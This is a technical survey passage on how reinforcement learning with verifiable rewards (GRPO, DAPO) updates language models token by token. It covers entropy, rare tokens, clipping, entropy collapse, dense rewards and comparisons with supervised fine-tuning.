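With a positive advantage, the update raises the sampled token's logit and lowers each rival's in proportion to the rival's probability. A negative advantage reverses both. The rivals' probabilities add up to $1-p$, so the pushes on them add up to the same size as the push on the sampled token. The sum of the absolute values, known as the L1 norm, is therefore

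$$\lVert \nabla_z J \rVert_1 = 2\,|w|\,(1-p)$$

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* that, for every DAPO token that clipping has not cancelled, the absolute values of the gradient over the logits sum to 2|w|(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and w is its weight in the objective. This sum is 0.02|w| for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.4|w| for one with probability 0.3. Developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each model weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a token's share of the total gradient matters more than the absolute size of its gradient.

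To find the typical update at a position, average over the tokens the model might draw there, holding |w| fixed:

$$\sum_v p_v \cdot 2\,|w|\,(1-p_v) = 2\,|w|\Big(1-\sum_v p_v^2\Big)$$

The quantity in brackets is the chance that two independent draws would give different tokens. An even choice between two tokens gives 1.0|w|, while a 0.99 to 0.01 split gives 0.04|w|, one twenty-fifth as much. Uncertain positions therefore tend to receive larger updates, even though entropy does not appear in the algorithm.

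However, entropy only loosely predicts update size. A distribution with one token at probability 0.9 and 10,000 others sharing the rest equally has almost the same entropy as a four-token split of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but its average update is 0.38|w| instead of 1.4|w|.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, connect entropy to learning in another way. They ask how far the next-token distribution would shift if one already knew whether the response would succeed. Averaged over outcomes, the shift equals the mutual information between the token and the reward, and it cannot exceed the entropy:

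$$I(o_t;\, r) \le H_t$$

Entropy is therefore only an upper limit on how much the choice of a token can reveal about the outcome. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 0.693 nats of information, so the limit adds nothing for tokens with entropy above that level. In the original masking study, the entropy threshold for the top fifth of tokens was 0.672, just below that level.

He and colleagues split tokens into four types, by whether the response was correct and whether entropy was above or below the group's average, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one type at a time. Within correct responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same AIME 2024 accuracy as training on high-entropy ones. It also led to a 12% lower share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Within wrong responses, the model learned about 1.5 times faster from high-entropy tokens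 than from low-entropy ones. Training on low-entropy tokens improved the model early on, but the gains soon levelled off.

### Rare tokens at confident positions

A position whose updates are small on average can still produce a large one when a rare token is drawn. In the settled position with one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01, drawing the likely token produces an update of 0.06|w|, while drawing a rare one produces 1.98|w|, or 33 times as much. The rare tokens come up in only 3% of draws but account for half of the expected gradient size. Because the position's entropy is only 0.17 nats, an entropy mask would discard it whichever token was drawn.

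Such a draw can be very useful. If it leads to the only correct response in a group of eight, the advantage is +2.65 and the rare token's update has size 5.2. The likely token, in each of the seven wrong responses, gets an update of about 0.02 in the other direction. But many rare draws are slips that the model later corrects, or odd wordings that make no difference, and the formula gives them updates just as large. A single batch contains too few examples of each for their updates to cancel out.

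Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, argue that low-probability tokens dominate the updates and that this harms training. They prove that the size of the gradient a token sends to any layer lies between two multiples of $|w|(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $w$ is its weight in the loss. Each multiplier is a product of one constant per layer, so the bounds could be far apart in a deep network. Measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model suggest a tighter relationship, in which the size of the gradient over all parameters is roughly proportional to $1-p$.

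Yang and colleagues trained a model on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. They divided the tokens in a batch by probability and applied the update from one group at a time. Updating on only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating on those likely tokens directly did. When the update included all tokens, slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens with positive advantages became more likely, although the objective was to raise them all. So even within one step, the tokens that supply the gradient can differ from the tokens whose probabilities change.

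They proposed two remedies. One rescales each advantage according to the token's probability:

$$\hat{A}'_{i,t} = \big[\alpha\,p_{i,t} + (1-\alpha)\big]\,\hat{A}_{i,t}$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$, the setting for the puzzles, the least likely tokens keep about 70% of their weight. This correction is mild, since a token with probability 0.01 still gets an update 23 times as large as one with probability 0.97. The other method, Lopti, splits the tokens at a probability of 0.5 and updates the unlikely ones first, so that the second update, on the likely tokens, can correct any harm the first did to them. The reverse order did worse than plain GRPO and eventually made training collapse.

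Reweighting improved a 3-billion-parameter model's score on the puzzles by 35.9% relative to GRPO. Lopti improved it by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. On mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, each method gained about one point on average, and combining them gave no further benefit. Dropping the likely tokens made GRPO much worse on the puzzles.

### Keeping uncertain tokens and restraining rare ones

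The entropy mask and the reweighting conflict on only some tokens, even though Wang and colleagues reported gains from keeping only high-entropy tokens, which are often low-probability ones. The mask selects positions by their entropy, while the reweighting depends on the probability of the token drawn. At the settled position, the mask discards a token with probability 0.01 and the reweighting reduces its influence by 30%, so both weaken it. They conflict over the token with probability 0.97, which the mask also discards but Yang and colleagues want to protect.

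*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) attributes the difference to how many times the optimiser updates the weights before the model writes new responses. Wang and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, and Yang and colleagues made 2.

Clipping does nothing at the first update, so rare tokens have their full influence. Each further update moves the weights away from those that wrote the responses, and the probability ratios spread out. For a small change in the logits, the variance of the ratio for a token of probability $p$ is approximately

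$$\mathrm{Var}(r \mid p) \approx \kappa^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\kappa$ grows with the size of the change. Measured ratios fit this well, with an exponent of 1.90 ± 0.14 instead of 2.

If $\kappa$ is 0.3, the ratios of tokens with probability 0.1 have a standard deviation of 0.27. If those ratios are normally distributed, about 23% of them exceed the usual upper limit of 1.2. For tokens with probability 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.03, and almost none exceed the limit. Clipping therefore mainly removes low-probability tokens. In DAPO runs with 16 updates per batch, it removed 35–50% of tokens with probabilities below 0.4 and 5–15% of those above 0.8.

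A rare token's large gradient therefore raises its expected contribution, while its falling chance of avoiding clipping lowers it. Rare tokens dominate when there are few updates per batch, because the gradient matters more, but more likely tokens dominate when there are many. This change, termed gradient dominance reversal, appeared in the gradients of Qwen2.5-7B during mathematics training. The formula behind the prediction is less well supported, because it assumes that a token's advantage follows exactly from how far its ratio has moved, which is not true of GRPO's shared advantage.

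The clipped tokens are mostly unlikely tokens sampled at low-entropy positions. This suggests why an entropy mask might be stable with 16 updates, since it leaves out the tokens that clipping would affect most erratically.

The study also compared the gradient from each group of tokens with the full gradient, using its size and the average angle between its 128 main directions and those of the full gradient. An angle of 0° means the directions are the same, and 90° means they are unrelated. A group's gradient can exceed 100% of the full gradient's size because the remaining tokens dilute or offset it.

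| Tokens supplying the gradient | Size relative to full gradient (%) | Angle to full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 0.2 | 409 | 27.8° |
| Probability above 0.8 | 50 | 42.9° |
| High entropy | 340 | 44.2° |
| From responses with positive advantage | 122 | 40.5° |
| From responses with negative advantage | 92 | 28.0° |

Rare tokens produce a large gradient that points in much the same direction as the full update. High-entropy tokens produce a gradient nearly as large, but it is no closer in direction to the full update than the gradient from tokens the model is confident about. Wrong responses affect the direction of the update more than correct ones do, even though their gradient is slightly smaller.

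Clipping also changes the gradient's direction. The ordinary clipped gradient is almost the same size as one computed from the same samples in a single step, but the angle between them is 47.4°. Without the clip, the gradient grows to about 200 times its normal size, so removing it is not a solution.

### Do the two methods trade places?

If the number of updates explains the conflict, restraining rare tokens should help with 2 updates per batch and hurt with 16, while the entropy mask should do relatively better with 16. The same study ran both methods in both settings. It also introduced ACPO, which divides tokens into five bands by probability and sets a wider clipping range for bands whose ratios vary more. The table gives average scores in per cent for Qwen2.5 models. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and the last four rows show results on questions about tables.

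| Task and model size | Updates per batch | DAPO | Rare tokens restrained | Most uncertain 20% | Least uncertain 80% | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 2 | 38.7 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 39.9 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 16 | 36.0 | 26.5 | 35.0 | 30.1 | 38.7 |
| Countdown, 3B | 2 | 73.3 | 65.8 | 70.6 | 61.8 | 75.7 |
| Countdown, 3B | 16 | 74.4 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Tables, 3B | 2 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
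| Tables, 3B | 16 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| Tables, 7B | 2 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 69.8 |
| Tables, 7B | 16 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 66.6 |

On mathematics and Countdown, the change between settings fits the prediction. With the move to 16 updates, the restraining method's score fell by 7 points on mathematics and 8 on Countdown, while the entropy mask's score fell by less than half a point on mathematics and rose by 3 on Countdown. The two methods differed little on the table questions.

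However, neither method reliably beat plain DAPO. The entropy mask beat it in one of eight comparisons, with 2 updates per batch, where the theory gives the least reason to expect an advantage. Restraining rare tokens beat it in three, all on table questions. The experiment helps to explain how the methods respond to reusing a batch, but it doesn't reproduce the gains it was meant to reconcile.

The comparison also has problems, and the restraining method might have lost less in a fairer one. In the mathematics runs, the 16-update setting used a quarter as many prompts per update, so it made four times as many updates over the same data, each noisier. The restraining method combined reweighting with Lopti at $\alpha = 0.3$, although Yang and colleagues recommend using only one of them on mathematics and setting $\alpha$ to 0.1.

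ACPO had the best score, or tied for it, in every row. Some of its advantage comes from looser clipping. On Countdown with 16 updates, DAPO's score rose from 74.4% to 75.9% when every token had a fixed upper clipping limit equal to the widest that ACPO used. ACPO scored 76.3%.

### Removing rare tokens from the samples

Huang and colleagues tested the importance of rare tokens by preventing the model from writing them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO but sampled the responses with top-p, a common setting that keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total and discards the rest. Performance dropped substantially with a total of 0.95 and dropped further with lower totals.

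The filter acts mainly on the exception described above. With a threshold of 0.95, it keeps all four tokens when their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At the settled position, it keeps only the token with probability 0.97, so the model can never sample the alternatives. The result is evidence that some of what the model learns starts from unlikely choices at positions where it is confident.

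Very unlikely tokens at confident positions don't necessarily need large updates. The relative surprisal method, which did better than full training in every comparison, leaves them out of the update but still lets the model write them. Such a token changes how the response continues, and the model can learn from everything that follows. Top-p sampling removes these continuations along with the tokens. He and colleagues sampled with the same 0.95 limit in their main experiments, so rare tokens at confident positions could contribute little to those results.

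Huang and colleagues also tried the reverse of Yang and colleagues' reweighting, multiplying each advantage by $1 + \alpha(1-p)$ so that rare tokens count for more. On the same base model, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC competition, DAPO scored 42.1%, restraining rare tokens scored 43.1%, and boosting them scored 43.8%. The two opposite changes both improved on DAPO, but by amounts that could easily be noise.

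The difference was clearer in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which was 57.9% for DAPO, 53.6% with restraint and 62.3% with the boost. Restraint may therefore make the model more consistent on problems it can already solve but reduce the variety of its answers. However, the restrained runs also used a tighter upper clipping limit (0.24 instead of 0.28) because the looser one proved unstable, and this may explain part of their difference from the other runs.

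### Entropy collapse

Loss of variety is a general problem in this kind of training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and then continued towards zero. By step 200, the models had already made 76% of their eventual improvement. The relation between performance $R$ and average entropy $H$ fits

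$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model. The fit implies that performance rises steadily as the number of plausible tokens, $e^H$, shrinks towards one, and stops at $b-a$ when no uncertainty remains. Cui and colleagues conclude that models trade entropy for performance. The fit alone can't establish this, because any two quantities that change quickly and then level off during the same training run will be closely related.

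Their account of why entropy falls follows from the softmax. If an update changes each logit by $\Delta z_v$, then for small changes

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim p}\big(\log p_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

Raising the logit of an already likely token makes the covariance positive and lowers entropy, while raising the logit of an unlikely token does the opposite. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, adding 0.1 to the first token's logit lowers entropy by about 0.01 nats, and adding it to the second's raises entropy by about the same amount. In the experiments, the covariance was positive through most of training because the tokens with higher advantages tended to be already likely.

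*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested positive and negative advantages separately. Entropy collapsed most severely when training used only tokens with zero or positive advantage, and it stayed high when training used only tokens with zero or negative advantage. Most tokens in any response already had a high probability under the model, so rewarding them sharpens the distributions and penalising them spreads probability to the alternatives.

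Cui and colleagues propose controlling entropy by acting on a very small share of tokens. They score each token by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and advantage, then multiplying the two differences. Their Clip-Cov method removes some of the highest-scoring tokens from the update, while their KL-Cov method keeps them but penalises changes to the model's distribution at those tokens.

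Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with probability 0.99 in a correct response with advantage +1.73 scores 0.5. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong response with advantage −0.58 scores 2.5, because making an unlikely token even less likely also makes the model more certain. The same rare token in a correct response scores −7.5, so neither method restricts it. In this example, Clip-Cov restricts rare tokens only in wrong responses, which is more selective than the rule of Yang and colleagues.

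verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page from an open-source training library, gives average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training an agent, describes a run in which Clip-Cov acted on a fraction of 0.0002, or one token in 5,000. Entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 instead of collapsing, after several other remedies had failed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) narrows the target further, with its strongest KL penalty on tokens that have both high covariance and low entropy.

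Selecting tokens by covariance may not be essential to preventing entropy collapse. In the *Revisiting Entropy* experiments, a baseline that clipped randomly chosen tokens with positive advantage also prevented it. As with the entropy mask, random selection achieved much of what targeted selection did, at least for keeping entropy up.

### Does rewarding each step separately help?

All these methods start by giving every token equal credit, then adjust it. A dense reward instead estimates how much each part of the response changed the chance of success, which approximates the ideal credit.

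In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better estimates justify the extra tokens they require. They cut each response at five points and had the model write four continuations from each. The share of correct continuations estimates the chance of success from that point, and each of the six segments gets credit for the change in that chance between its start and its end. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems. The full study included 1,668 runs on six small models.

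After the same number of updates, the model with dense rewards was 1.5 points ahead of ordinary GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With equal token budgets, the GRPO model received 584 updates and the dense-reward model 50, and the dense-reward model finished 14.3 points behind. Generating text in bulk takes less time than training on it, so the gap narrowed to 7.8 points at equal training time.

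Using one continuation per cut reduced the two deficits to 6.8 and 2.2 points. Singh and colleagues then gave four versions of the method as much training time as GRPO needed to use its token budget, and none beat GRPO. The two closest trailed by 1.1 points, although the uncertainty range for one of them included a small gain.

Predicting the chance of success from the model's internal activations takes less compute than sampling continuations. With the same number of tokens as GRPO, one version of this method finished 0.4 points behind GRPO and another finished 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the predictor took extra time, and at equal training time both versions finished behind GRPO, the first by 1.2 points and the second by 0.7.

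A gradient measured at one step is a poor guide to the result of many steps, which also limits what we can learn from the angles between groups of tokens. In one test, the part of the dense reward's update that went beyond reweighting whole responses pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best direction. Yet in a separate set of runs, giving the dense reward a high weight lowered the score by 12.4 points, even though the directions continued to agree throughout training.

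These results apply to models of up to 4 billion parameters and responses of at most 768 tokens. Singh and colleagues note that VinePPO, an earlier method that estimates success at every reasoning step, was reported to outperform GRPO with a different training recipe. Dense rewards could also be more useful in very long responses, where equal credit is crudest, but each continuation would take far more compute to generate.

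## How much of a response does reinforcement learning alter?

Researchers compare the original and trained models on the same text to find where their behavior differs, since training on selected tokens doesn't show this. On mathematics problems, the two models give nearly the same next-token distribution at most positions.

### Comparing two models on the same text

In *Sparse but Critical*, the researchers run both models over responses that the RL model wrote. At each position, they measure the gap between the two next-token distributions with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

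$$\mathrm{JS}_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{base}} \,\|\, M_t\big] + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{RL}} \,\|\, M_t\big], \qquad M_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{base}} + \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}\big)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.693 nats), when they have no token in common. KL divergence has no maximum and becomes infinite if one model assigns zero probability to a token that the other might write.

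Many of the study's analyses count a position as changed only when its divergence is above 0.1 nats. This is a fairly high threshold, and the model's most likely token can change without reaching it. For example, if the base model splits 60:40 between two tokens and training reverses the split, the divergence is only 0.02 nats. A reversal has to start from about 72:28 to reach 0.1.

The researchers sampled with a top-p limit of 0.7 and, by default, compared the distributions after applying the same limit. The limit hides some changes. If both models give the same token more than 70% probability, it removes every other token and the divergence is zero, even if one model gives that token 97% and the other 75%. The limit also exaggerates other changes, raising the divergence for the 72:28 reversal from 0.1 nats to the maximum. However, the overall pattern was the same when the researchers used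 estimates of the full distributions.

### Most positions barely change

The main experiments use two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B and 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL, which was trained with GRPO under tighter constraints. This difference may partly reflect how much each model learned, since the base model scored 8% on AIME 2024, SimpleRL 26%, and the DAPO model 45%.

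The changes were similarly sparse on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They were also sparse in Mistral-Small-24B, a non-Qwen model, and in a Qwen3-8B model trained for nearly twice as many steps as the study's 7-billion-parameter model.

The choice of text could have affected these results, because the RL model's responses tend to contain tokens to which it assigns high probability. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* checked this with three pairs of base and RL models, measuring each pair on text written by both models. The distributions of entropy and KL divergence were nearly identical whichever model had written the text. The signed log-probability change, which is a token's log-probability under the RL model minus its log-probability under the base model, did differ, with a long positive tail on the RL model's text and a long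 negative tail on the base model's. KL divergence measures how far a distribution moved, but not whether the token in the text became more or less likely.

Some of this sparsity is unsurprising, because any two competent models will finish a word or copy a number the same way. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a useful comparison because it could also have left such positions unchanged.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes much more

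Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same mathematics questions. One version learned by GRPO from whether its answers were correct, and the other imitated correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. They measured each version's KL divergence from the base model on MATH-500 and on IFEval, an instruction-following test that has little to do with mathematics. They also measured how far the tokens in each version's responses had moved in the base model's ranking.

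*The Imitation Game* (2026) used a simpler count. The trained model writes its most likely token at every position, and the researchers check how the base model ranks that token. The table compares the two training methods.

| Measure | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on MATH-500, Huan and colleagues | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence on IFEval, Huan and colleagues | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average change in rank, Huan and colleagues | 0.98 | 10.6 |
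| Token was the base model's first choice, *The Imitation Game* | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Token was its second or third choice, *The Imitation Game* | 4.8% | 15.6% |
| Token ranked lower than third, *The Imitation Game* | 0.2% | 5.5% |

In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the RL model changed less than the SFT model in the table even though it improved more at math. It scored 87.8% on MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the SFT model and 60.4% for the base model. The gap in how much the two models changed was largest on IFEval, where SFT moved the model about fifteen times as far as RL did. The SFT model's IFEval score fell from 69% to 41%, while the RL model's stayed at about 70%.

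In a response to a math word problem, Huan and colleagues counted 15 tokens whose rank had shifted under RL and 390 under SFT. When they asked for a resignation email, the counts were 14 under RL and 158 under SFT, and the SFT model's shifted tokens included many instances of "wait" and "alternatively". These counts partly reflect response length, because a model that has learned to deliberate at length writes more tokens that could shift.

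*Sparse but Critical* found the same contrast between SFT and RL on Qwen2.5-32B, where SFT raised the divergence throughout the response. *SRFT* (2025) also found it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where RL left numbers and the statements of proofs largely unchanged.

In these experiments, the change may be sparse because of the text the model was trained on rather than the rewards. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, whose tokens it already gave fairly high probabilities, while the SFT models in the first three studies were trained on text from other sources. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers would help separate the two explanations, but none of the three studies included that comparison.

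### Sparse change can still be large

A small number of changed positions can make whole responses much more or less likely. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the RL and base models give to complete responses, the divergence between them is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over text the RL model writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\cdot \mid q, o_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid q, o_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

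Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the RL model differs from the base model at only 20 positions, by 0.5 nats each. The total difference is 10 nats, although the average is only 0.01 nats per token. The RL model therefore gives a typical response of its own about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times the probability that the base model gives it. Differences of 0.001 nats at each of the other 980 positions would add about one more nat.

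A KL divergence that looks small in a training log can add up to a large change over a long response. *The Imitation Game* describes a KL divergence from the starting model that stayed below 0.004 during GRPO as remarkably small. If that is an average per token, as is usual, the total could reach about 5 nats over the 1,330-token responses the model was writing by the end. The trained model would then be about 200 times as likely as the starting model to produce such a response, on a geometric average.

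JS divergences don't sum this way, because the divergence between two distributions over whole responses is also at most 0.693 nats. In either case, a large total doesn't show that the changes improve the answer, since the models could differ only in their choice of synonyms. Testing whether the changes help requires cross-sampling, in which one model writes the response and the other chooses some of its tokens.

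### Where in the response the change falls

For both 32-billion-parameter RL models, the average divergence is highest near the start of the response, falls through the middle and rises slightly towards the end. *Sparse but Critical* relates the early peak to the choice of an overall approach, and the later rise to how the model formats its answer and when it stops.

The early peak might instead come from how little context the base model has at the start. At the first token, it has only the prompt. By the middle of the response, it also has hundreds of tokens in the RL model's style, and may predict the rest better simply by continuing in that style. The comparison can't separate this effect from a real concentration of change at the start.

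Individual responses vary a lot around the average, with isolated positions of high divergence throughout. The horizontal axis shows position as a fraction of the response's length, so the first 1% of a 5,000-token solution is 50 tokens and could contain several separate choices.

Whether reinforcement learning changes a position depends more on the context in which the model writes a word than on the kind of word. Digits, operators and the structural parts of equations are common at unchanged positions, while function words and reasoning terms are common at changed ones. But "the" is among the most frequent tokens at changed positions, even though the divergence is low at the great majority of places where it appears.

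### Confident choices change too

The positions that reinforcement learning changes mostly have high entropy under the base model for SimpleRL, but for DAPO they cover the whole range, including positions where the entropy is close to zero. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't alter only uncertain positions. Most unchanged positions have low entropy, but a noticeable minority have high entropy, so training can also leave a position unchanged when it counts as a forking token.

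This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that RLVR mainly adjusts uncertain tokens. Their evidence came from changes in entropy, which can be small even when the preferred token changes. If a model goes from giving one token 97% probability to giving another token 97%, the entropy stays low, but the JS divergence between the two distributions is about 0.56 nats, not far below the maximum.

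However, the result is consistent with uncertain positions being more likely to change, because there are many more confident ones. Suppose the model is confident at 800 of 1,000 positions, and training changes 5% of those and 30% of the other 200. That makes 40 confident positions and 60 uncertain ones. Two fifths of the changes would then be at confident positions, although an uncertain position was six times as likely to change. Entropy would still help predict which positions change, but a mask based on it would miss much of the change.

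Changing a confident choice requires a large adjustment. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 50% means increasing its logit by 4.6 relative to the alternatives, whereas going from 40% to 50% takes only 0.4. Clipping limits how quickly an unlikely token's probability can rise.

The researchers tested the effect of clipping by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, with upper clipping limits of 0.28 and 0.2. This isolates clipping better than comparing the DAPO and SimpleRL models, which also differ in other ways. The tighter limit changed fewer positions than the looser one, and a smaller share of them had low entropy under the base model. Most were uncertain positions. However, the largest divergences were larger with the tighter limit, and the average divergence at the start of the response was higher. Part of the disagreement over uncertain tokens therefore comes from the training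 settings, but clipping alone is unlikely to explain Wang and colleagues' different conclusion, because they also used DAPO.

SFT changed far more of the response than DAPO did, yet its changes were more concentrated at positions where the base model had high entropy. This may be partly because the base model's predictions are uncertain when it continues text in an unfamiliar style.

### How the change develops during training

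The researchers also tracked the 7-billion-parameter DAPO model over 200 training steps. They took responses from the final model and measured how far each earlier checkpoint diverged from the base model on that text. The divergence rose throughout training, fastest at the positions that had already changed most. The 95th and 99th percentiles rose faster than the rest, so the change became more concentrated.

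Each checkpoint's set of changed positions was compared with the final set to see when the set settles. The overlap, which is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in either, rose slowly for most of training and then sharply near the end. This could mean the model learns its most important choices late, but the method could also produce the pattern. The overlap has to reach 100% at the last step, and a position whose divergence grows steadily joins the set only when it passes the threshold.

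### Mostly a reordering of existing candidates

At a changed position, the RL model's top token is usually one that the base model also ranked highly. *Sparse but Critical* compared the two models' top candidates at positions where their divergence exceeded 0.1. When the candidate lists contained two or more tokens, SimpleRL shared over 80% of its candidates with the base model on average, and DAPO shared slightly fewer.

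In about 30% of cases both models had the same first choice, so training had changed how strongly the model preferred that token but not its rank. The RL model's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

Reinforcement learning rarely turned a very unlikely token into the first choice. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's first choices at changed positions had a probability below 1% under the base model, and almost none of the SimpleRL model's did. The looser clipping limit made such promotions more common.

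Rare promotions can still add up over a long response. Under DAPO, at most 17% of positions had a divergence noticeably above zero, and 5% of those is at most eight or nine positions per 1,000 tokens. The base model gives each of the promoted tokens less than a 1% chance, so it would almost never write several of them in one response. Because these promotions are more frequent in the stronger models, the researchers suggest that they may contribute to better reasoning.

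### Does reinforcement learning only select existing abilities?

These measurements bear on a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found across several algorithms, model families and subjects that RLVR can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large $k$. The trained model then answers correctly more often, but the base model solves more problems given enough attempts. The 2026 paper supports the second view, arguing that without an outside source of exploration, RLVR mainly reweights responses the model already produces.

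Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@k can't settle the question. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With one success in eight attempts, the estimated $p$ is 0.125 and pass@256 is already 1 to fourteen decimal places. Further training on that problem can't improve its score, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches and so lower the score on other problems. The model could therefore gain new abilities while its total score falls.

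In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed in all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved.

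The problems that became solvable are weaker evidence than they appear. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some problems will go from unsolved to solved by luck.

An intervention by Chen and colleagues is more persuasive. They updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled responses were wrong, which standard GRPO learns nothing from. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. These updates had no correct response to reinforce, so they could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely and leave more probability for all other responses.

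*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. When every step of a solution has to be right, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each of 40 steps right 70% of the time completes all 40 about once in 1.6 million attempts. Raising its accuracy to 95% per step gives it a success rate of 13%. Greater accuracy on steps the base model could already do therefore lets it complete solutions it almost never completed before.

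The same reasoning limits what the token measurements can show. Even if the RL model's preferred token was always among the base model's top three, the base model might never have chosen the right one at every changed position in a single response. RL could therefore enable the model to solve new problems by only changing which of the base model's likely tokens it selects, so the two sides may partly be describing the same change at different scales.

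Some evidence that reinforcement learning creates new behaviours comes from a model's internal features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) scored these features by how closely they were linked to reasoning. Thirteen had scores indistinguishable from zero in the first few checkpoints and clearly positive scores by the end. The paper concludes that RLVR built these reasoning behaviours from scratch, but training may have amplified behaviours that were already in the base model and too weak to detect.

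How much training reorders the candidates also depends on the algorithm. In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) repeated the candidate comparison on 30 problems that the base model solved at most twice in eight attempts. GRPO again kept about 80% of the base model's top candidates at changed positions. Their own method, RLRT, kept only about half of the top 20. RLRT was also more than ten times as likely as GRPO to rank first a token that the base model had given a probability below 0.001. This is stronger evidence than the overlap in candidates, because the lower-ranked tokens in a top-20 list may have almost no probability.

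RLRT computes each token's probability twice, once normally and once with a correct solution added to the prompt. In correct responses, it gives extra credit to tokens that were more likely without the solution, on the theory that these reflect an approach the model found for itself. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 27.9% after RLRT and 19.8% after GRPO. It solved 63.3% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts after RLRT, compared with 40.0% after GRPO. Kim and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics. GRPO and DAPO tend to stay within the base model's candidates at least partly because of how they assign credit, and other forms of reinforcement learning need not do the same.

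## Do the altered tokens account for the better answers?

Reinforcement learning changes a small share of the tokens in a response, but those changes could be a side effect of whatever improves the answers. *Sparse but Critical* tests this by generating responses with either the original or the trained model and taking some of the tokens from the other. On competition mathematics, replacing between a dozen and a few hundred tokens per response was enough to produce or remove the entire improvement in accuracy.

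### Cross-sampling in both directions

Cross-sampling builds a response one token at a time:

1. Both models read the prompt and the text so far, and each computes its next-token distribution.
2. If the JS divergence between the two distributions is at or below a threshold, the main model draws the token.
3. If the divergence is above the threshold, the second model draws it.
4. The token joins the text that both models read at the next position.

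In the forward direction, the base model writes the response, except at certain positions where the RL model supplies the tokens. This tests whether those tokens are enough for the base model to reach the RL model's accuracy. The reverse direction puts base-model tokens into the RL model's responses, to test whether the RL model can still answer correctly without its own tokens at those positions.

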